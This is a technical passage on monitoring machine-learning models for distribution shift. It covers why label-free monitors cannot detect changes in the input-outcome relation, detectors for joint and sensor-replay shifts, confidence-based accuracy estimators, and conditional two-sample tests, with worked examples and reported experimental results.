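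The limit also applies to the model's predictions, its confidence and the disagreement between several fixed models, because all of these are functions of the inputs. Solozobov suggests that disagreement between models could expose an attack even when the input distribution appears unchanged. This can work only if the joint distribution of the inputs has changed and the other monitors have failed to detect it. In example A, a model that copies $S$ and a model that copies $Z$ start to disagree more often, although the histogram of each input stays the same. In example B, where $Z$ is the only input, no set of fixed models could detect the change.

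The limit on detection without labels depends on what the monitor observes, which can include more than the model uses. In the commuter example, a record of the repairs would have been enough to detect the change.

### Experiments with changed labels and unchanged inputs

Sanderink demonstrated the limit on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. She kept 10,000 test images fixed and reassigned their labels in 95 different ways, so that the network's average loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.26. She then tested how well eight label-free measures could identify the assignments on which the network did badly, using AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. All eight scored exactly 0.5, which is chance.

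Sanderink acknowledges that this result was guaranteed, because none of the measures uses the labels. It is useful mainly as a comparison with her second experiment, which used the same network and measures on images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The measures scored between 0.982 and 0.999 in that experiment, so they work well when the cause of the errors is visible in the images.

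Solozobov ran a similar check on 1.37 million loans issued by the American company Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. A logistic regression trained on the 2008 loans predicted defaults in the later years. Four monitors tracked the model's scores, its inputs, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence. Solozobov then flipped a growing share of the default labels, from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards. As the proof implies, none of the monitors' values changed.

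On the unaltered loans, two of the four monitors raised an alarm in 2009, and all four did so every year from 2012, because borrowers and lending standards had changed. When Solozobov also added noise to three of the inputs, the measured drift in the inputs and scores generally rose, but from 2012 the combined alarm was already at its maximum and could not rise. An operator would have known that the population had changed, but not whether the relation between inputs and defaults had changed too.

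Solozobov also cites a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues, which found that fully unsupervised detectors cannot detect a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ unless a covariate shift accompanies it. Eck and colleagues, also cited there, had the opposite problem with deployed supply-chain models in 2022. Every test they ran on the distributions was highly significant, but none of the differences mattered in practice.

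### Outcomes that are partly known

Sanderink gets around the limit by using early information about the outcome. Her main model ranks up to 100 American stocks related to AI by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. She compares each ranking with the returns over the first five days instead of waiting the full 20 to check it. An alarm goes off when the agreement stays below its usual level for long enough.

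This early signal identified breakdowns in the ranking with an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.714 for a signal that waited for the full returns. Their false-alarm rates were similar, at 9.9% for the early signal compared with 8.6% for the slower one. Of 21 breakdowns without visible input drift beforehand, the early signal detected ten and the slower one five when both had the same false-alarm budget. When both detected a breakdown, the early signal had a median lead of 25 trading days.

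The evidence comes from a historical simulation, and Sanderink chose the stocks with hindsight. The stock data also support the impossibility argument less clearly than the relabelled images do. Over 1,865 trading days, the label-free measures had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.55 for identifying days with a poor ranking. But signals based on past outcomes scored only 0.51 on the same task, so poor rankings on individual days may be hard to predict.

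The method also requires the early outcome to help predict the final one. A missed first payment is probably a strong predictor of loan default, but a patient's condition the day after an operation may be a weak predictor of survival five years later.

### What fixed marginals still guarantee

Sometimes the total number of outcomes is known before anyone can match them to individual predictions. For example, a bank may know how much of a loan portfolio has defaulted before it has linked the defaults to the model's scores. This total and the model's rate of positive predictions together limit how accurate the model can be.

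Let $Z$ be a yes-or-no prediction with $P(Z=1)=a$, and let the outcome have $P(Y=1)=b$. Let $t$ be the probability that both equal 1. It cannot exceed $a$ or $b$, and it must be at least $a+b-1$, because the probabilities cannot add up to more than one:

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\le t\le\min(a,b)$$

The probability that both equal 0 is $1-a-b+t$, so the prediction and the outcome agree with probability $1-a-b+2t$. Substituting the two limits for $t$ gives

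$$|1-a-b|\;\le\;P(Z=Y)\;\le\;1-|a-b|.$$

Recall, the share of positive cases that the model finds, is $t/b$.

| Predicted positive, $a$ | Actually positive, $b$ | Possible accuracy | Possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% to 100% | 75% to 100% |
| 30% | 5% | 65% to 75% | 0% to 100% |

If half the cases are positive and the model predicts positive half the time, its accuracy can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. When both rates are 5%, accuracy can't fall below 90%, but the model can still miss every positive case. For example, if 50 of 1,000 patients are ill and the model flags 50 healthy ones instead, it makes 100 errors and is 90% accurate, which is worse than the 95% it would get by flagging nobody.

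The lower limit on recall is above zero only if $a+b$ exceeds 100%, as in the third row. For rare diseases, fraud and equipment failures, the marginals can therefore stay stable even when a model has stopped finding any of the cases it is meant to find.

The upper limit can prove that a model is failing. If a model flags 30% of patients and only 5% are ill, at least a quarter of its predictions are wrong. The calculation requires knowing $b$ in the new period. If $b$ could have changed, the rate of positive predictions alone is consistent with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

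### Detecting a change in how the inputs relate

Several kinds of test can detect a change in the joint distribution $P(X)$ even when every per-feature marginal is stable, as in example A.

A correlation monitor compares the correlation between every pair of inputs in a reference period with that in a recent window. The correlation between $S$ and $Z$ falls from 0.4 to −0.4. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs, so each pair needs a stricter threshold to avoid frequent false alarms. A simple correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by 190. Even with this correction, about 60 patients per period would give 80% power in example A. If $S$ matched the disease only 55% of the time, the monitor would need about 1,600 patients per period.

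Correlation monitors take little computation and show which pair of inputs has changed, but they can miss changes that involve three or more inputs. Suppose each of three inputs is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one period the number of ones is always even, and in the next it is always odd. Every pair of inputs is independent in both periods, so their correlations stay the same even though the two periods have no combination of values in common.

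A joint MMD test compares whole input vectors, so with a characteristic kernel and enough data it can detect any change in $P(X)$, including one that leaves each input's own distribution the same. The analyst puts the inputs on a common scale and sets the threshold with a permutation test. In example A, with a kernel that counts only identical vectors, the squared MMD is $4\times0.2^2=0.16$ for the pair and zero for each input alone. As in the earlier chain of risk factor, disease and laboratory test, unrelated inputs dilute this value, and adding five fair coin flips as inputs reduces it to 0.005. The test also doesn't show which inputs are responsible for the change.

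A classifier-based test turns the problem into prediction:

1. Label the reference cases 0 and the recent cases 1.
2. Train a classifier on part of the pooled data to tell them apart.
3. Measure its accuracy on the rest, with the two groups given equal weight.
4. Raise an alarm if the accuracy exceeds 50% by more than chance would explain.

The best classifier for example A predicts "recent" when $S$ and $Z$ disagree, and it is right 70% of the time. Doubling the accuracy and subtracting one gives the total variation distance, 0.4. A weaker classifier gives a smaller value. For example, a logistic regression on $S$ and $Z$ without an interaction term would be right 50% of the time, because neither input alone distinguishes the periods.

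DataFix, a program introduced in *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2023), looks for the inputs responsible for a shift. It trains random forests, which combine many decision trees and can learn from combinations of inputs, to tell the two samples apart. It removes the inputs that contributed most to telling them apart, then trains again. It generally stops when the estimated distance between the samples falls to 0.02 or when it has removed half the inputs. A final step discards inputs that were likely identified by mistake from the list of those responsible.

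DataFix was tested on real datasets with between 8 and 198,473 inputs, under ten kinds of corruption. Two kinds preserved every marginal. One shuffled each affected input separately across cases. The other shuffled a group of inputs together, which kept the relations within the group but broke those with the remaining inputs. Methods that examine one input at a time failed completely on both, while DataFix detected them.

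### Which input changed, and whether it matters

It can be impossible, even in principle, to tell from the data which input changed. If $S$ and $Z$ are the only inputs in example A, for instance, removing either one makes the shift disappear. A second symptom $W$, also right 75% of the time, would help. After the code reverses, $Z$ would disagree with both symptoms more often, while the symptoms would still agree with each other in 62.5% of cases, so the simplest explanation would be that $Z$ changed.

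But the inputs would have the same joint distribution if both symptoms had reversed and the code had not. Barrabés and colleagues rule out such explanations by assuming that most inputs are intact and looking for the smallest set whose removal ends the shift. This assumption is reasonable for faulty sensors but riskier when one cause can affect many inputs, as when a hospital replaces its records system.

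A model that predicts the disease by copying $Z$ drops from 90% to 10% accuracy if the code reversed, but stays at 90% if the symptoms reversed. An alarm about the joint distribution is equally strong in both cases, so it can justify an investigation but can't show whether the model is still accurate.

### Adversaries who copy a sensor's distribution

An attacker who knows that a monitor checks each input separately can design an attack to pass the check. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2020) considers an attacker who controls some sensors in a network and replays their readings from an earlier day. Each compromised sensor keeps its usual distribution but loses its relation to the sensors the attacker can't see or control.

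Their test asks whether each sensor's distribution given all the others has changed. For sensor $j$, with $x_{-j}$ standing for the readings of the others, the null hypothesis is

$$q(x_j\mid x_{-j})=p(x_j\mid x_{-j})\quad\text{for every }x_{-j},$$

where $p$ is the reference distribution and $q$ the recent one. The analyst estimates both conditional distributions, measures the difference between them and averages it over the other sensors' readings. To find out how large this average gets by chance, the analyst repeats the calculation on random samples from the pooled data. The network raises an alarm if any sensor exceeds its threshold, and the sensor with the largest difference is the suspect.

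Estimating a separate conditional distribution for every sensor is slow. Kulinski and colleagues avoid this by fitting one model to the joint distribution of all the sensors and using the slope of its log density:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x_j\mid x_{-j})=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\big[\log p(x)-\log p(x_{-j})\big]=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x)$$

The term $\log p(x_{-j})$ drops out because it doesn't depend on $x_j$. One gradient calculation therefore gives the slopes for all the sensors. The test statistic for sensor $j$ is the average squared difference between its slopes under the two fitted models.

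One simulation of 25 sensors broke the relation between one sensor and the rest by shuffling that sensor's readings. It varied how much information the other sensors carried about that sensor, measured by mutual information, which is zero for independent variables. For normally distributed readings and natural logarithms, a mutual information of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 between the sensor and its best prediction from the others, and 0.01 corresponds to about 0.14.

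| Mutual information | Slope-based test: precision | Slope-based test: recall | One test per marginal: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 86% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 55% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 13% | 0% |

Recall is the share of attacks in which the test raised an alarm and identified the right sensor, and precision is the share of alarms that identified the right sensor. The slope-based test took 0.04 seconds. A version that estimated the conditional distributions from each case's nearest neighbours took 2.2 seconds and had lower precision at every level, though it caught more of the attacks on the most weakly related sensor.

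The results were much worse on real data in their original time order. Kulinski and colleagues used household energy readings, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths in ten American states. With thresholds from ordinary resampling, the test raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was an attack, because the data drifted naturally. Thresholds that allowed for drift reduced recall to 9% for energy, 2% for gas and 0% for COVID-19. Shuffling the time order removed the drift but kept the relations between sensors, and recall rose to between 83% and 100%.

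A more flexible density model raised recall on the energy data to 63%, but only 55% of its alarms were correct. Since half the tests involved an attack, the model must have raised an alarm in about 51% of the tests without one. The main difficulty on real data is therefore separating an attack from ordinary change, which a simulation with a fixed reference distribution doesn't test.

### Dependency detectors on industrial data

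Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant, and on a real sodium test loop with 143 measurement and control channels. Blakely added artificial disturbances to recordings of normal operation and set each detector to flag at most 0.1% of normal samples. At one sample every 30 seconds, this allows about three false alarms a day.

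Two of the detectors look for broken relations between channels. One is a Bayesian network, which models the channels' joint distribution as a graph. The other uses correlations and checks whether one channel's past helps to predict another. In the second of four severity tiers, the better of the two flagged at least 84% of disturbed samples for five of the seven disturbances in the simulation, but 2% or less for eight of the nine on the real plant.

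Relations between channels may still be useful on real plants. The best of four classical detectors flagged nearly every disturbed sample for seven of the nine disturbances on the real plant. One of the four, principal component analysis, also relies on correlations, because it learns the directions in which the channels normally vary together. The Bayesian network used only 25 of the 143 channels, which may have excluded some of the disturbed ones. The two systems are also different processes, so the drop can't be attributed to simulation alone.

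No family of detectors found the replay attack, in which earlier readings replace live ones, and the flagged share was 0% on both systems. Every replayed value is genuine. Blakely's measure counts individual samples, whereas Kulinski and colleagues compare windows of hundreds of samples. If an attacker replays every channel together, each sample looks normal even when the channels are examined jointly. The sequence may still reveal the attack, because noisy sensors rarely repeat a long series of readings exactly, but a monitor would have to store past readings and search for repeats.

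Another of Blakely's results shows how the limit applies to a single statistic. A change-point detector that used only each channel's rate of change scored exactly 0.5 on the real plant when a disturbance shifted channels by a constant amount, because adding a constant doesn't change the differences between successive readings. When a disturbance froze sensors at a fixed value, the detector scored below 0.5, because a frozen sensor's readings vary less than a healthy one's. Detectors that compared the level of the readings found the frozen sensors easily, so it helps to combine monitors that measure different things.

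### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

Some methods try to estimate the model's accuracy directly. The simplest averages the probability that the model gives to its predictions. This works if the model's probabilities are correct and $P(Y\mid X)$ hasn't changed. When some drivers and train passengers switched to bicycles in the earlier example, a model with the right probabilities would have given its prediction a probability of 80% for each remaining driver and train passenger and 50% for each cyclist. The average would have fallen from 74% to 68%, matching the model's accuracy.

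Example A violates the second condition. The model is 96.4% confident when $S$ and $Z$ agree and 75% confident when they disagree. Its mean confidence is

$$0.7\times0.964+0.3\times0.75=0.90$$

in training and

$$0.3\times0.964+0.7\times0.75=0.81$$

after the reversal. Confidence falls from 90% to 81% while accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. A monitor could detect the fall in confidence, but anyone who read 81% as an estimate of accuracy would be wrong by 71 percentage points. In example B, confidence would stay at 86% while accuracy fell to 14%.

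Other estimators rely on different assumptions, which follow from how they are calculated. The last column gives their estimates for example A after the reversal, when the true accuracy is 10%.

| Estimator | Calculation | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Mean probability of the predicted class | This probability is right on average in the new data | 81% |
| Difference of confidences | Old accuracy minus the fall in mean confidence | The gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same | 81% |
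| Average thresholded confidence | Share of new cases above a threshold, set so that the share of old cases above it equals the old accuracy | The share above the threshold still equals the share that are correct | 77% |
| Confidence optimal transport | Cheapest match between predicted probabilities and the old class frequencies | Class frequencies are stable and the probabilities remain reliable | 81% |
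| Two-model agreement | Share of cases on which two separately trained models agree | Two models disagree as often as one of them is wrong | 100% |
| Learned error predictor | Mean error predicted by a second model | Errors depend on the inputs as before | 81% |
| Importance weighting | Errors on old labelled cases, reweighted to match the new inputs | $P(Y\mid X)$ is stable and the old data cover the new cases | 81% |

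The figure for thresholded confidence assumes random tie-breaking, since the model has only two levels of confidence. The figure for two-model agreement assumes that both models had enough data to learn the same rule, which is to copy $Z$. They would then never disagree, so this method would estimate 100% accuracy even in training, where the true accuracy is 90%.

Sanderink also tested the entropy of the predictions and their nuclear norm, which measures how confident and varied they are. To convert either measure into an estimate of accuracy, an analyst needs labelled examples of earlier shifts and has to assume that the next shift will follow the same pattern.

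Even when the inputs show the problem, a method can rank batches well but estimate their accuracy badly. On Sanderink's corrupted images, average confidence had an AUROC of 0.998 for identifying the bad batches, but its accuracy estimates were off by 23 percentage points on average because the network was overconfident. Thresholded confidence ranked the batches equally well, and its estimates were off by only 6 points.

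Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. For example, under label shift, only the share of ill patients changes. In example A, the symptom and the code agree in 70% of both ill and healthy patients before the reversal, so under label shift they would agree in 70% of any mixture. The observed agreement after the reversal is 30%, which rules out label shift. This check does not rule out covariate shift, which allows any change in $P(X)$ among cases that the old data cover, but assuming covariate shift leads to the wrong estimate of 81%.

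No estimator can solve this problem in example A. The inputs have the same distribution whether the code or the symptom reversed, so any label-free method gives the same range of answers in both cases, even though the model's accuracy is 10% in one and 90% in the other. The outcomes of ten randomly chosen patients would nearly always show which case applies. The model would almost certainly get five or fewer of them right if it were 10% accurate, but would have only about a 0.2% chance of doing so if it were 90% accurate.

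## Testing with labels whether the relation between inputs and outcome has changed

Once outcomes are known, an analyst can compare two samples of labelled cases, such as a model's training data and last month's cases. An ordinary two-sample test can't distinguish a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ from one in $P(X)$, so the analyst has to test $P(Y\mid X)$ separately. This is harder, and for continuous inputs it is impossible without further assumptions.

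### The hypothesis and the easy case

Let $G$ be 0 for a case from the old sample and 1 for a case from the new one. The null hypothesis is

$$P(Y\mid X=x,\,G=0)=P(Y\mid X=x,\,G=1)\quad\text{for almost every }x,$$

where "almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. An equivalent statement is that $Y$ is independent of $G$ given $X$. In other words, for someone who already knows the inputs, knowing which sample a case came from doesn't help to predict its outcome. The same test, with any variable and its direct causes in place of $Y$ and $X$, checks that variable's mechanism.

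Both samples must cover the same range of inputs, because we can't compare outcomes at input values that occur in only one sample. $P(X)$ can still differ between the samples within that range. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) point out in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that the test can therefore check whether a shift is a covariate shift before anyone reweights training data on that assumption.

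The problem is easy when the inputs take only a few values. For the commuters, an analyst can shuffle the season labels separately among the drivers and among the train passengers, and recompute the difference in lateness after each shuffle. The share of drivers who arrive late differs by 60 percentage points between the seasons, but after a shuffle it typically differs by about 8. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) call this a local permutation test in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* and prove that it keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size and any test statistic, even if the share of drivers has changed.

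The test needs several cases with the same inputs. If 1,000 cases are drawn uniformly at random from the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 yes-or-no inputs, there is a 62% chance that no two cases match and the test has nothing to shuffle. With continuous inputs, no two cases match exactly.

### Why no test works for all continuous distributions

Lee and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every test, including those that don't shuffle. Suppose the inputs and outcome are continuous, and a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every pair of distributions with the same $P(Y\mid X)$. Then its power is at most 5% against every pair in which $P(Y\mid X)$ differs, however large the change or the samples. Ordinary two-sample tests don't have this problem. For example, a permutation test on the joint distribution has a guaranteed false-alarm rate and can still have high power against many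 particular changes.

A changed relation between inputs and outcome can look exactly like an unchanged but very irregular one. Suppose that patients with a blood pressure near 140 had a 20% risk of heart failure in the old sample and a 60% risk in the new one. The obvious explanation is that $P(Y\mid X)$ changed, but the risk could instead have always depended on the twelfth decimal place of the reading, at 20% for an even digit and 60% for an odd one. If nearly all patients with an even digit were in the old sample and nearly all those with an odd digit were in the new one, $P(Y\mid X)$ would be the same in both samples and only $P(X)$ would differ, on a scale too fine to see. This explanation is absurd, but a test that is valid for every distribution has to allow for it.

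Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof of the corresponding result for conditional independence, which Shah and Peters first established in 2020:

1. Take any distribution in which $P(Y\mid X)$ differs between the samples, and draw a very long list of $M$ cases from it. Because $X$ is continuous, no value of $X$ occurs twice in the list.
2. Treat the list as a population. Within it, $X$ determines both $Y$ and $G$, so $Y$ is trivially independent of $G$ given $X$. The null hypothesis holds, and a valid test rejects it at most 5% of the time.
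3. Draw $n$ cases at random from the list. They are distributed like $n$ fresh cases unless the same entry comes up twice, which has a probability of at most $n(n-1)/2M$.
4. The test's power on fresh cases is therefore at most 5% plus $n(n-1)/2M$.

With 1,000 cases and a list of a billion entries, the power is at most 5.05%. This limit approaches 5% as the list grows, and the list can be as long as we like, so the power cannot exceed 5%. Lee and colleagues extend the result to samples of fixed sizes.

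An analyst can escape the theorem by ruling out irregular relations. For example, suppose that moving the inputs by a distance $d$ changes the outcome's distribution by at most $L\times d$. The measure of change here is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The analyst divides the inputs into bins no wider than $h$ and shuffles within each bin. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate is then at most

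$$\alpha+Lh\sqrt{2n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen level. This guarantee is expensive. For one input between 0 and 1, with $L=1$ and 1,000 cases, keeping the excess below one percentage point takes about 4,500 bins. If the cases are spread evenly, only about 110 pairs of them share a bin. With more inputs, the bins empty out much faster.

Practical tests therefore rely on other assumptions, and their guarantees usually hold only approximately in finite samples. One approach assumes that regression can estimate how the outcome and the sample label depend on the inputs. Another assumes that the analyst can estimate how $P(X)$ differs between the samples.

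### Converting a test of conditional independence

Since the null hypothesis is a statement about conditional independence, an analyst can pool the samples and use an existing test of conditional independence. The generalized covariance measure, or GCM, is one of the simplest. It uses one model to predict the outcome from the inputs and another to predict the sample label from the inputs. For each case, it multiplies the two prediction errors:

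$$R=\big(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\big)\big(G-\mathbb{E}[G\mid X]\big)$$

Under the null hypothesis, the average of $R$ should be close to zero. The test divides this average by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

The GCM does not detect the change among the commuters. In the pooled data, half the drivers are late and half are from the autumn data, so each error is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. The product of the two errors is $+0.25$ for 80 of the 100 drivers and $-0.25$ for the other 20, an average of $+0.15$. The average among the train passengers is $-0.15$, so the two averages cancel.

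This will happen often when the marginals are stable. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that a case with inputs $x$ belongs to the new sample, and let $\mu_0(x)$ and $\mu_1(x)$ be the average outcomes at $x$ in the old and new samples. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[e(X)\,(1-e(X))\,(\mu_1(X)-\mu_0(X))\big].$$

If $P(X)$ is the same in both samples, $e(x)$ is constant, and the expression is proportional to the change in the average outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the GCM then detects only changes that a comparison of $P(Y)$ would also detect. A variant, the projected covariance measure (PCM), first uses part of the data to learn where the samples differ, so that differences in opposite directions don't have to cancel.

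Most tests of conditional independence assume that $X$, $Y$ and $G$ are drawn together at random, so the number of cases in each sample should be random too. In practice it is usually fixed. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, argue that pooling the samples isn't sensible for this reason. Lee and colleagues solve the problem by discarding a few cases:

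1. Choose a total slightly smaller than the number of cases available.
2. Draw at random how many of these should come from the old sample, as if by tossing a coin for each case, weighted by the samples' relative sizes. The rest come from the new sample.
3. If either sample has too few cases, stop without rejecting the null hypothesis.
4. Otherwise, take the required number from each sample, mix them and run the test.

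One version of the procedure keeps 341 of the 400 cases when each sample has 200, and 3,785 of the 4,000 when each has 2,000. Lee and colleagues prove that, as the samples grow, the converted test retains the original test's false-alarm rate and its ability to detect a change.

In one simulation with a sample size of 2,000, the correction reduced the false-alarm rate of RCIT, a fast kernel-based test, from 50% to 5%. It made little difference to the false-alarm rates of the GCM and PCM. For a test that measures variable importance with random forests, it raised the rate from 4% to 28%.

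### Reweighting one sample

The second approach removes the difference in $P(X)$ and then compares the joint distributions. Let $r(x)$ be the density of the inputs at $x$ in the old sample divided by their density in the new one. $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in both samples exactly when

$$p_{\text{old}}(x,y)=r(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x,y).$$

The procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate $r(x)$ from part of the data. A common way is to train a classifier to tell the samples apart from their inputs alone and convert its predicted odds into a ratio.
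2. Give each remaining case in the new sample a weight of $r(x)$.
3. Test whether the weighted new cases and the old cases have the same joint distribution of inputs and outcome.

In the earlier example, 10 drivers and 10 train passengers out of 100 commuters switched to bicycles. The number of drivers fell from 40 to 30, so each remaining driver gets a weight of 4/3. Six of these 30 drivers are late, and their combined weight is 8, which equals the number of late drivers before the switch. The other groups also match, so the weighted comparison correctly shows no change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

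For the third step, Lee and colleagues develop two kinds of test. One is the classifier-based test described earlier, with the outcome as an additional input and the new cases weighted. Under the null hypothesis, every classifier has a weighted accuracy of 50%. For the commuters, the total variation distance between the seasons is 0.6, so the best classifier has an accuracy of 80%. It guesses "autumn" for late drivers and punctual train passengers, and "spring" for everyone else.

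The other kind of test uses a weighted MMD. With $v=(x,y)$ for a whole case and a prime for a second, independent case from the same sample,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(v_{\text{old}},v'_{\text{old}})]+\mathbb{E}[r(x_{\text{new}})\,r(x'_{\text{new}})\,k(v_{\text{new}},v'_{\text{new}})]-2\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_{\text{new}})\,k(v_{\text{old}},v_{\text{new}})].$$

Both tests require a good estimate of $r(x)$, because any error in the weights leaves a difference in $P(X)$ that can look like a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. The classifier test needs the more accurate estimate. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues used 80% of the data to estimate the ratio and 20% to compare the samples, then rotated the split so that every case was used in the comparison.

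### Comparing outcomes at similar inputs

Kernel-smoothing tests avoid both the conversion and the density ratio. They compare the outcomes of cases with similar inputs, giving more weight to closer neighbours. Yan and Zhang use the conditional energy distance, which at each $x$ is the square root of

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|Y_0-Y_1|-\mathbb{E}|Y_0-Y_0'|-\mathbb{E}|Y_1-Y_1'|.$$

The subscripts are the values of $G$, and all the outcomes come from cases with inputs $x$. The expression is zero only if the two outcome distributions at $x$ are identical. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals twice the squared difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.72 for both the drivers and the train passengers. Since the expression is never negative, changes in opposite directions can't cancel when the test averages it over $x$.

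The test keeps each case's inputs and replaces its outcome with one drawn from similar cases in the pooled data. Repeating this many times shows how large the average gets by chance.

The drawbacks are bias and computing time. Neighbouring cases are similar but not identical, and with four or more inputs the resulting bias does not become negligible relative to random error as the samples grow. The number of steps needed to compute the statistic is proportional to the fourth power of the sample size, so doubling the data multiplies the work by 16. When Lee and colleagues timed later versions of this kind of test on 2,000 diamonds with six inputs, a version based on the MMD took 314 seconds, while RCIT took 0.13 seconds.

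### Results on simulated and real data

Lee and colleagues compared 12 tests in 500 simulated runs per setting, with ten inputs and a 5% level. In the first scenario, the outcome was a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and the change added 0.5 to every outcome in the second sample. The inputs were normally distributed, and four of their averages differed by one standard deviation between the samples. A second version cut off all inputs below −0.5 and above 0.5, which makes the two samples overlap much more. For a sample size of 2,000, the results were:

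| Test | Full range: false alarms | Full range: power | Cut-off inputs: false alarms | Cut-off inputs: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted classifier | 2% | 9% | 6% | 99% |
| Weighted MMD | 7% | 9% | 6% | 100% |
| GCM | 4% | 70% | 6% | 93% |
| RCIT | 5% | 61% | 4% | 96% |
| Kernel smoothing (MMD) | 6% | 49% | 8% | 100% |

The two weighted tests were nearly useless when the inputs had their full range, and even perfect weights would then have been very uneven. By a standard approximation, a weighted average from the second sample would be only as precise as an ordinary average of about 1.8% as many cases with the full-range inputs, and about 73% as many with the cut-off inputs.

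In the second scenario, the change removed the effect of one input and cut the noise variance from 100 to between 10 and 20. With a full range of inputs and a sample size of 2,000, PCM detected this in 100% of runs, RCIT in 98%, and GCM in only 4%. The formula for $\mathbb{E}[R]$ shows why GCM usually missed it. The input that lost its effect had an average of zero in both samples, so the changes in the average outcome cancelled, and GCM doesn't respond to a change in variance alone.

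No test was best in all three scenarios. At the smallest sample size, 200, RCIT gave too many false alarms in every scenario, with a rate of 17% in the first.

The researchers also created artificial shifts in two real datasets, the prices of about 53,000 diamonds and the critical temperatures of about 21,000 superconductors. To change $P(X)$, they selected cases for the second sample with a probability that depended on the square of one input. They then drew the outcomes separately from the inputs, using the same distribution in both samples under the null hypothesis and different distributions under the alternative.

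Most of the weighted tests kept false alarms close to 5% on the diamonds dataset, which had six inputs, and their power grew with the sample size. On the superconductors dataset, which had 81 inputs, several of them gave too many false alarms when a linear logistic regression estimated the density ratio. The ratio depended on a square, which a linear model can't represent, although the same mismatch did little harm on the diamonds dataset. A more flexible kernel logistic regression controlled false alarms much better, but took between 13 and 700 times as long. The GCM's false-alarm rate on the superconductors dataset rose slowly as the sample grew.

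These experiments provide little evidence about changes that leave the marginals stable, because each change in $P(Y\mid X)$, in both the simulations and the real data, also changed $P(Y)$. A simple comparison of outcomes could have detected many of them. The commuter example is harder, and the GCM fails on it at any sample size. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) notes that much of the early work also compared only conditional averages or other moments, and that comparing full conditional distributions remains difficult when there are many inputs.

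### When the input distribution is known to be the same

If $P(X)$ is identical in both samples, then $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same exactly when $P(X,Y)$ is the same. The analyst can therefore use an ordinary permutation test on whole cases, keeping each case's inputs and outcome together. With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the observed one}\}}{1+B}.$$

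This test is valid for continuous inputs, any number of inputs, any sample size and any statistic. The hardness theorem does not apply when $P(X)$ is known to be the same in both samples, because its counterexamples all need a hidden difference in $P(X)$. In the blood pressure example, the hidden difference was that the twelfth decimal place was mostly even in the old sample and mostly odd in the new one.

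*Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) describes a more general version for samples with different input distributions. This version redraws the sample labels using $e(x)$, the probability that a case with inputs $x$ belongs to a given sample, instead of shuffling them uniformly. When $P(X)$ is the same in both samples, $e(x)$ is constant and the method becomes the ordinary shuffle. A stable $P(X)$ therefore means the analyst doesn't have to estimate $e(x)$, which is otherwise the only function that needs estimating.

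A valid test can still have low power. *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (2026), which studies data with two outcomes for each set of inputs, warns that a standard joint test can lose much of its power when there are many inputs. The inputs contain no sign of the change, so including many of them makes the change harder to detect, just as unrelated inputs diluted the MMD in example A.

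The shuffle is valid for any statistic, so the analyst can choose one that focuses on the outcome. In *Measuring the Discrepancy between Conditional Distributions*, Yu, Shaker and colleagues (2020) measure the difference between the joint distributions and subtract the difference between the input distributions. With 30 inputs and 500 cases per sample, two versions of their statistic detected the hardest simulated change in 50% to 67% of runs. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the conditional KL divergence detected it in 34%.

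Yu and colleagues present their shuffle as a general test for changes in $P(Y\mid X)$, but its guarantee also requires $P(X)$ to stay the same, as it did in those simulations. If $P(X)$ differs, both shuffled samples mix old and new inputs, so they don't show how the statistic would vary between the real samples under the null hypothesis.

### Why a passed input test is not enough

A test of $P(X)$ can miss small differences that together have a large effect on the outcome, so finding no difference does not show that the inputs are stable.

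Suppose an outcome is the sum of 20 independent inputs. Between two samples of 1,000 cases each, every input's average rises by 0.04 standard deviations, and the relation between the inputs and the outcome stays the same. Separate tests on the inputs, corrected for running 20 of them, detect no change in about 71% of cases. But the outcome's average rises by 0.18 of its standard deviation, and a permutation test that compares average outcomes detects this rise about 98% of the time. An analyst who saw both results would wrongly conclude that $P(Y\mid X)$ had changed.

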